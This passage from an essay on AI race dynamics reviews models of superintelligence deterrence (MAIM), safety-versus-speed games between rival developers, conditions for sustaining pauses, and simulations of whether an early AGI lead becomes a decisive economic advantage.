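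In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides MAIM into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If the sabotage happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as described.

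The numbers are one analyst's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising all three by 10 points would change it to 39 percent, and lowering them by 10 would change it to 15 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are much more confident about the first two claims. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, though they accept that deterrence needs measures to stabilize it.

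### Detection and timing

A saboteur has to recognize the danger in time to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal acknowledges. Inspectors can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI lies in data and private code.

Delaney doubts that American laboratories could keep Chinese intelligence services out, so he worries less about whether a government can get information about a rival's AI system than about whether it can interpret it. Even with an accurate picture of the system, a government may fail to predict what it will make possible. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might not react until it was too late.

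Another problem for MAIM is that it depends on the speed of progress. If a sudden breakthrough gives the United States a decisive lead, China may have no time to respond. If progress is slow, China may keep up by imitating or stealing American systems, in which case it has no need for sabotage. MAIM fits best between these cases, when an American lead would take months or years to become decisive.

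There is also no obvious point at which to act. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but a country can enlarge its data centers and training runs a little at a time, so no single step seems worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its drones, but it would probably send more drones if it knew that NATO countries would never shoot them down. China could also start with minor sabotage and make its limits clear by escalating gradually. This would leave time for negotiation, but also for the United States to move its computers underground or spread its training runs over many sites.

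Sabotage is easiest early, before the rival has protected its project, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

### Reducing the reason to attack

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways for a state at risk of attack to avert one: protecting its AI industry, threatening retaliation, and reassuring its rival.

Protection means making an attack likely to fail, for example with hardened buildings, better computer security, decoys and spare capacity. Most of the expense comes at the start, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Even a small chance of success may tempt an attacker if the attempt costs almost nothing, as some cyberattacks do. Mueller also counts as protection a strike on the rival's offensive forces before the rival can use them, which could itself start a major war.

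Threats of retaliation work best against large attacks. It would be obvious who had launched a missile bombardment of American data centers, but a state might expect to get away with a cyberattack or arson. Damaging the attacker's AI industry in return may also be a weak punishment, because a state that is losing the race could welcome an exchange that sets both sides back.

Reassuring a rival, for instance by sharing technology or being open about research, makes peace more attractive to it. Mueller mentions that a state could even deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable, so that rivals would know they could respond if it misbehaved. Doing so would conflict with protecting that infrastructure.

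The two-year example suggests that reassurance may be more effective than general threats. B prefers attacking to peace by 120 to 110, so a punishment of more than 10 that applied only to attacking this year would stop it. But if A becomes better at hurting B in any war, B's position next year also gets worse and A can offer it less, so B's cost of war would have to rise from 20 to more than 40 before it preferred peace. A believable promise to give B more than 20 next year, instead of 10, would prevent the attack without any threat.

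Mueller also allows that China might not want to attack. It could let the Americans make the discoveries if it expected to put them to better use, and it would then gain more from espionage than from sabotage. A strong second-mover advantage would remove much of the motive for preventive war.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military capabilities an adversary gains from AI. Their priority is to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win or slow it, and they draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of preventive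 war.

Developing new capabilities first is less of an advantage if a rival can counter them. In the two-year example, if B could keep A's later chance of winning below 60 percent, B could expect more than 20 next year and would have no reason to attack. Unlike MAIM, this approach does not require B to judge when to sabotage A, or A to prove that it has stopped. But B would need to be confident in its defenses before knowing what weapons they had to stop, since those weapons may not exist yet.

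### A fast or slow approach to AGI

Kreps considers a long approach to AGI more dangerous than a quick one, although more time would help states build defenses and negotiate. During that time, states know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and a longer wait gives them more chances to misjudge one another. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under deep uncertainty. Once AGI arrives, it might reduce misunderstandings, for example by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

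Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress well enough to form similar expectations, through published test results and signs of how much computing power each developer uses. Much of the benefit she describes may come from this openness rather than speed. Slow development might be just as safe if it were equally open, while a secret sprint would leave rivals uninformed and short of time. Brundage objects in the same collection that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, expect uncertainty to make states more cautious, because a state that does not know how large its lead is or how long it will last has less reason to gamble on it.

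Speed also strengthens the preventive motive. In Fearon's model without a final year, B attacks if A's chance of winning jumps from 30 to 36 percent in one year. If the chance instead rises from 30 to 70 percent by 5 points a year, A can compensate B each year, so B never has a reason to attack. Faster progress toward AGI could therefore reduce the danger that Kreps describes but give a well-informed rival more reason to strike, unless both states reached AGI at about the same time.

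## Models of the race to develop AI first

AI developers choose their own speed, and they can often go faster by taking less care. Fearon's models of war leave out this choice because they fix in advance how fast a rival grows stronger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to model the choice formally, and later papers have mostly extended its model or disputed its assumptions.

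In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI first. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

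If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams with enmity e chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. With two teams and e = 0.5, it is zero. Cutting safety a little helps a team win, but it also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer when there are more rivals, so each team has less to lose by cutting safety.

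Knowledge of capabilities usually raises the chance of disaster. The table shows that chance for two teams with e = 1. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities have neither reason to cut safety. This result depends on teams choosing their level of safety only once. They can learn how close the race is, but they cannot respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too.

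### Care or haste

In the game by Abraham and colleagues, two countries race to develop AGI. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. Each country chooses whether to be careful or to hurry. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both lose c, which represents the shared risk.

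Hurrying raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x whatever its rival does, so it brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). Against a careful rival, it also brings the cost c. A country will therefore hurry in every case if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain from hurrying is then 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 60 each | 60 each |
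| Only one hurries | 66 for the hasty country, 34 for the careful one | 51 for the hasty country, 19 for the careful one |
| Both hurry | 50 each | 35 each |

When c is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries hurry and end up with 50 each instead of 60. When c is 25, a country that hurried alone would fall from 60 to 51, so mutual care is stable. But mutual haste is stable too, because a country that took care alone would fall from 35 to 19.

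Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on trust. Taking care always gives up the 16, but it avoids the cost only if the rival is careful too. With c at 25, a country should take care if it thinks the chance of a careful rival is above 64 percent (16 divided by 25). With c at 100, the threshold falls to 16 percent. A larger shared danger therefore reduces the trust needed for cooperation, but never to zero, so a country that is certain its rival will hurry should hurry too.

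This assumes that A is larger than B. If the second developer did better, as in the markets where Gal-Or found a second-mover advantage, developers would have no reason to hurry.

### When one country cares less about winning

Abraham and colleagues leave unequal payoffs to future research, but their formulas are enough to calculate an example that is not in their study. In this example, c is 10 and country 1 has the same payoffs as before. Country 2 gets 40 if it wins and 20 if it loses, so winning is worth only 20 more to it than losing.

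Hurrying gains country 2 only 4 (0.2 × 20), which is less than the cost. If country 1 took care, country 2 would get 30 by taking care and 24 by hurrying, so it would not hurry alone. But country 1 gains 16 by hurrying, which is more than the cost, so it hurries whatever country 2 does. Country 2 then bears the cost whether or not it hurries, so it can raise its payoff from 16 to 20 by hurrying too. Country 2 hurries only because country 1 does, though an observer might conclude that both badly wanted to win.

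The inequality between the countries also makes it possible for both to take care. Suppose that country 1 had to choose first, publicly and irrevocably. If it took care, country 2 would too, and country 1 would get 60. If it hurried, country 2 would also hurry, and country 1 would get only 50, so it would choose to take care. This would not work if both countries were like country 1, because the second to choose would hurry whatever the first did. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach between unequal rivals than between equal ones, as long as the more ambitious rival can prove that it has not secretly reversed its choice.

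### Does the careful winner prevent the disaster?

In the RAND game, both countries lose c even if the careful one finishes first. This is hard to reconcile with the game's assumption that haste is dangerous because it produces a riskier kind of AGI, since nobody has built that kind if the careful country wins.

If the cost instead arises only when the winner was hasty, and A, B and x stay the same, a country facing a hasty rival has a 30 percent chance of preventing the disaster by taking care. Mutual care then becomes stable once c is above about 23, instead of 16. Once c is above about 53, each country does better by taking care even if it is sure that its rival will hurry, whereas no cost is high enough for that under RAND's assumption.

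RAND's version has some merit, because a hasty country that loses may still finish its own system, and a careless program could leak dangerous technology or provoke a war before anyone has won. The truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. But the choice between them determines whether a sufficiently terrible danger can stop a race without any trust, and this is largely why two recent models reach opposite conclusions.

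*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers rivals who are already racing and must decide when to deploy. The loser gets almost nothing. The paper argues that an equally shared loss cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful deployment is worth 100 to whoever makes it, and that any deployment has a 30 percent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 300. A developer that deploys first can expect −20 (70 minus 90). One that lets its rival deploy can expect −90, because it runs the same risk with no chance of the gain. Each developer therefore deploys at an expected loss, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

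A worse disaster would not change the gap of 70 between these two figures. It would only increase the number of cases in which developers deploy at a loss, which the paper calls the "suicide region". By the same reasoning, a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not slow the race, because the prize would remain.

The paper attributes its disagreement with RAND to timing, since Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins. The models also differ in what each side believes about its rival, which seems more important. In the RAND game, too, a country that is sure its rival will hurry ignores the downside. The suicide region requires both sides to be sure that their rival will hurry and to expect the loser to get almost nothing.

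Sharing the prize would weaken that second condition. If the winner in the example had to give up half of its prize, neither side would gain by deploying first, because each could expect −55 either way. The paper also proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause. It acknowledges that nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster, but argues that liability would still deter developers because they cannot be sure a failure would be that complete. Liability would have much less effect on a government that expected to win control of the world.

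### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a large enough danger can stop a race. In the paper's model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A winner that raced causes a disaster 15 percent of the time, while a winner that paused never does. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses C in a disaster.

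For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, the paper's formulas give three ranges of C at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty it plots. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

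Unequal capabilities can lead one state to race while the other pauses. Suppose the stronger state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. It pauses whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4, because it is likely to win anyway. The weaker state pauses only once C is above about 3.6, since racing is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races.

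In this model, if both states pause, one of them still wins and safely receives the full value of superintelligence. "Pausing" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. States would need a stronger reason to give up superintelligence altogether, so the thresholds would be higher.

Roussel and colleagues think governments may be nearing the point where a moratorium is in their interest, because experts and the public have become more worried about AI. Their evidence includes open letters, the creation of government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. The thresholds concern how bad leaders think a disaster would be compared with how good victory would be, and none of this evidence measures that.

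### Repeating the choice

Countries can change course during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which happens with probability p, the countries receive interim returns from their progress so far. Each gets C (here a return rather than a cost) if both were careful and D if both were hasty. If only one was hasty, it gets F.

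If each country sticks to one choice throughout, mutual care is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the numbers used earlier and a shared cost of 10, the second bracket equals 6. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, a developer must earn at least 0.67 more per round by being careful than by hurrying alone. This condition is hard to meet, because faster development would normally bring in more money.

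Cooperation is much easier if the countries can react to each other. Suppose that both take care until one of them hurries, after which both hurry for good. Mutual care then holds if

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) + p × (F − D)

If the interim returns are all zero, this reduces to c > (1 − p) × 16. When p is 0.9, a country that cheats has only a 10% chance that AGI will arrive before its rival responds. The country therefore gains 1.6 on average from cheating and loses 10.

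In this calculation, the rival notices cheating after one round. If a country could cheat for ten rounds before its rival noticed, AGI would have a 65 percent chance of arriving in that time, the expected gain would rise to 10.4, and the country would do better by cheating than by cooperating. With payoffs unchanged, whether the two countries cooperated or raced would depend only on how quickly they could detect cheating.

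### Seeing a rival stop

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. If both men meant what they said, they face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would keep racing even if it knew that the others had paused.

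In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite these remarks and model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing the leading technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

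Suppose that another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent risk of disaster. If its rival has already stopped, the firm does better by stopping too. Earlier in the race, when the risk was 1 percent, it would have continued even if its rival had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk exceeds the gain, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Competing firms may still develop the technology further than a monopolist would, but competition does not lead to certain disaster.

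Slow news changes this. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and it remains exposed to the danger that the rival creates. If news is slow enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, though equilibria in which the firms stop still exist. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when the rate at which firms detect a stop is below

rα / (λ − α + β)

where r is the discount rate, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ is the risk of disaster per period. In the paper's example (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1), the threshold is 1/15, so the firms can cope with an average delay of up to 15 periods.

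A higher λ lowers the threshold, so cooperation becomes easier as the technology becomes more dangerous. In the suicide region, by contrast, danger does not deter deployment. The results differ because a firm in this model can end the danger by stopping, since its rival will follow, while in the suicide region the rival deploys regardless.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival would never stop. Firms can stop together on a known date, or one can stop alone and hope that the other notices and follows. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop alone, but it also gives a firm more reason to ignore the agreed date and keep going until it sees its rival stop.

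In one example, each firm puts the odds that its rival would ever stop at about 1 to 11. Stopping together can work if news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, neither stopping together nor stopping alone works, and both firms race until disaster. If it takes less than 0.6 periods, stopping alone is worthwhile. This low level of trust is enough because the example assumes a technology that would almost certainly destroy both firms within a few periods. With a smaller danger, the firms would need more trust, but partial improvements in monitoring could still do harm.

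### Hidden progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change how fast they develop AI whenever they like, since it is unusual for a company to stop for good. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Because existing AI may be dangerous even if nobody develops it further, a disaster is possible whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Firms can avoid the danger by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

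If the annual risk of disaster is the same however advanced AI is, firms cannot sustain pacing when that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is an equilibrium. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are possible. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. For example, if a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 20 percent (α) and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent (β), and safety research advances AI at half speed (g = 0.5), the thresholds are 5 and 10 percent a year. Firms would therefore run a 4 percent annual risk of disaster indefinitely but could agree to avoid a 6 percent risk.

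Now suppose that rivals cannot see a new system until its developer deploys it. A firm can then break an agreement in secret, and with these numbers it gains half a year's lead for every year its system stays hidden. It keeps that lead after its rival finds out and starts racing too. If both firms also discount future profits at 15 percent a year, the paper's formula implies that they can sustain pacing at a 6 percent risk only if systems stay hidden for less than about 2.1 years. At a 5.2 percent risk, the limit is about five months. Above 10 percent, they can sustain pacing however long systems stay hidden.

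The limit is therefore very sensitive to a risk that nobody can measure to within a percentage point. This is a good reason to make the delay as short as possible instead of trying to calculate a safe one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside AI evaluators such as METR could track companies' internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues would seem to advise the opposite, since in their model disaster is more likely when teams know their rivals' capabilities. Teams in that model choose only once, so they cannot use the knowledge to cooperate. Firms that can respond to each other benefit from knowing whether a rival has kept its word. An evaluator inside a real company would probably learn both how fast the company was moving and how far it had progressed. Reporting only the speed might give most of the benefit with less of the harm.

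### More developers

Most of these models have only two players, and the effect of adding more varies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and any AGI they achieve is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

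This resembles the suicide region, but it results from the structure of the market, so a merger might stop firms from racing at a loss. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A government that limited computing power could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another.

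In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each new laboratory brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total. If every laboratory also adds its own danger, each may respond to new rivals by slowing down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five laboratories.

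### Why laboratories go too fast

Gan mainly asks how much of the excess speed comes from competing for a prize and how much comes from others bearing most of the danger. In Gan's model, three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

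A month's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger enough to outweigh the losses from waiting. If a common rule slowed all three laboratories together, their only loss would be receiving their profits later, and a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard would be enough. A laboratory deciding alone would need a reduction of 8.3 points: 0.25 for the later profits, 0.5 because it ignores the danger to the other two, and 7.5 because it risks losing the prize.

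| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for speed eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each laboratory first had to take into account all the danger its own research creates, that alone would lower the risk to 33 percent, and removing the reward for speed would then eliminate only 39 percent of the original difference. The two causes multiply each other, so the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference to the reward for speed, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed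 is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

These figures are weak evidence about real laboratories. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest explains most of the speed largely because nothing else in the model could. The calculation does show that impatience and indifference to others' losses would not be enough to make laboratories race this fast if slowing down reduced the danger as much as Gan assumes. A military prize would work the same way as a commercial one, so the model cannot be used to determine which motive matters more. Gan also assumes that the prize is worth having, which depends on how long an early lead lasts.

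Safety requirements alone do little to slow the race in this model. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories would put all their remaining computing power into capability, which would cancel part of the benefit.

Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published every discovery immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would advance everyone's AI, so each would take the whole danger into account. Armstrong and colleagues worried about a different kind of openness, in which rivals learn who is ahead but don't receive the discoveries. But a laboratory that kept some research private or published late would regain a reason to hurry. Gan's model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use whatever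 the laboratories published.

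## Simulations of whether an early economic lead lasts

Most models of the race to develop AI assume a prize for whoever finishes first. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, examines whether the winner's lead would then shrink or grow. It simulates two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AGI can do any work that humans can.

The simulations track three gaps between the economies. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI systems are, the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses them, and the hardware gap is how much more capacity the leader has to run them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

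Sytsma treats a first-mover advantage as a temporary push that widens the gaps for some months and then fades. A decisive economic advantage exists when the gaps keep widening on their own after the push ends. The size of a lead alone therefore doesn't determine whether it is decisive.

### How a gap can widen by itself

If T, D and H are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, the first two change as follows:

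yearly change in T = φ + λ₁T + βD

yearly change in D = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ(D − H)

The temporary pushes are φ and ξ. The technology gap's effect on itself is λ₁, which is negative if the follower catches up by copying and positive if better AI helps the leader build even better AI. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). The deployment gap's effect on itself, λ₂, is always negative in the simulations, because followers adopt the technology and the leader's market fills up. The last term represents a hardware shortage that holds back deployment, and it applies only when D is larger than H.

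If hardware is abundant, the last term disappears. Once the pushes have ended, the gaps close only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

The first condition requires that the gaps' effects on themselves, taken together, shrink them. The second requires that this shrinking outweigh the cross-feedback, in which deployment improves technology and technology increases deployment. Sytsma gives illustrative values for several possible futures, including a "scaling wall", where AI progress stalls, and a "development flywheel", where experience from deployment drives progress.

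| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 each |
| λ₁λ₂ | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Result | Gaps close | Gaps widen |

Suppose both gaps start at 1. Under the scaling wall, the technology gap loses 0.25 a year to copying and gains only 0.05 from deployment, so it shrinks. With the flywheel, it loses 0.2 and gains 0.9, and both gaps roughly double every year. Because the gaps are measured in logarithms, a leader that began 10 percent richer would be 21 percent richer after one year, 47 percent richer after two, and a hundred times richer within six.

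Hardware is unlikely to stay abundant while deployment grows this fast. Once it runs short, the leader learns only from the systems it can run, so its lead depends on how much of its extra income it invests in hardware. If μ is the strength of that investment and λ₃ is the hardware gap's effect on itself, the gaps in the flywheel case widen when βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). With Sytsma's values (μ = 0.1 and λ₃ = −0.2), the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gaps still widen, but they take about four and a half years to double instead of one.

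A μ of 0.1 corresponds to investing 10 percent of GDP a year in AI infrastructure, a level Sytsma associates with wartime mobilization. The gaps in this example would close if investment were below about 3.6 percent of GDP. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4 percent of world GDP in late 2025.

### Results of the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the strength of each feedback at random from a wide range. Investment responds quickly to productivity in some runs and slowly in others. He counts an outcome as extreme if the income gap reaches a hundredfold within 20 years.

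| Length of head start | Gaps close (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

How often the gaps close barely changes with the length of the head start. The stability test includes only the feedback terms, not the initial push, so the head start cannot affect the result, and the small differences come from the random draws.

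A longer head start makes the gaps larger. With average values and no feedback, a 24-month push would make the leader about seven times richer than the follower, while a 3-month push would make it about 28 percent richer. Many of the extreme outcomes after a long head start therefore began with an enormous lead. In the runs that Sytsma counts as diverging but that did not reach a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

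AI improved itself (λ₁ was positive) in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme outcomes, or 96 percent. Investment in hardware drove 80 of the others. The development flywheel alone drove only two, because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage. According to a shorter version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

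### How much the results depend on self-improvement

Most of the divergence in the table follows from the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so the shares are not probabilities. He drew λ₁ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs have a positive λ₁, which represents self-improvement. Those runs all fail the stability test, whatever the other values are.

About 78 percent of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-improvement ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs without it. In more than half of the runs without self-improvement, the gaps closed. If all of Sytsma's other ranges are accepted but self-improvement is given a one-in-ten chance, the probability of a hundredfold gap is about 13 percent. At even odds, it is 42 percent. The shorter version concludes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", which is true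 only if it is not exceptional to assume that self-improvement outpaces copying for up to 20 years.

The upper limit of 0.5 is also open to question. Sytsma uses an estimate that software progress doubles the effectiveness of computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If automated research made this four times as fast, the extra growth would be 4.2 a year. He assumes that half of this extra growth improves the quality of the technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after others copy it, which gives about 0.5. The quarter is a guess, and if only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2.

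This calculation gives the speed at which the gap would widen, but the equation multiplies λ₁ by the gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows. Starting from a technology gap of 0.5, steady widening of 0.5 a year would bring it to 5.5 after ten years, a 245-fold lead. Compounding at the same rate would bring it to 74 over the same period, a ratio with 33 digits. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

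A self-improving leader in Sytsma's equation pulls ahead doubly exponentially, which is faster than exponential growth but stays finite at every date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that other models have neglected this type of growth. Ord also gives another reason to doubt that such growth could continue for long, because he expects any faster-than-exponential period to end when developers can no longer shorten the time each round of improvement takes.

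### What the follower can do

Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times its own. The more effective of the two policies he tested was "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its hardware expansion. The strong version prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 percent of cases without self-improvement, but only 11.5 percent of cases with it.

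Part of this contrast comes from how he represents the policy. Strong denial reduces λ₁ by 0.06, while self-improvement can raise it to as much as 0.5, so most self-improving leaders continue to self-improve. A policy aimed more directly at AI research, such as the sabotage threatened under MAIM, might work better. The follower might also have no means of denial. At present the United States, the usual candidate for leader, is the one restricting exports of AI chips.

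Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for self-improving leaders. Strong denial succeeded against them about a quarter of the time if it began early. Without self-improvement, force mattered a great deal. At the fivefold gap, weak denial prevented 30.1 percent of extreme outcomes, less than a third as many as strong denial did. Strong denial also worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

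### Whether AI research is already accelerating itself

The crucial question is therefore how likely self-improvement is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by asking when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms, but new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates only if AI's help outweighs this growing difficulty.

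The simulations measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. In past data, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, so the process sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or increase it by about 15 percent per point.

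Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if those 16 points accounted for the entire gain, each point would have raised productivity by about 9 percent, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

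However, the effect could have risen recently without changing the average. If the first eight points had each added 3 percent and the last eight 15 percent, the average would still be 9 percent, but AI research would already have reached the threshold. The effect does seem to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that acceleration was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but weak evidence about the coming years.

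Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become much better at optimizing algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, while improving more slowly at most other work. A leader's advantage could then grow rapidly in AI research but remain modest in income. Sytsma's model can't represent this because it has a single measure of technology quality.

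### Whether acceleration favors the leader

The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap created by a fixed lead time. If AI capability doubles every year, a leader that is six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every two months, the same lead makes its systems eight times as capable. This is why Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

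But the delay may not stay fixed, because a follower can use what the leader discovers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that when organizations share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organization's research is. Everyone's progress would then accelerate, with no particular advantage for the leader.

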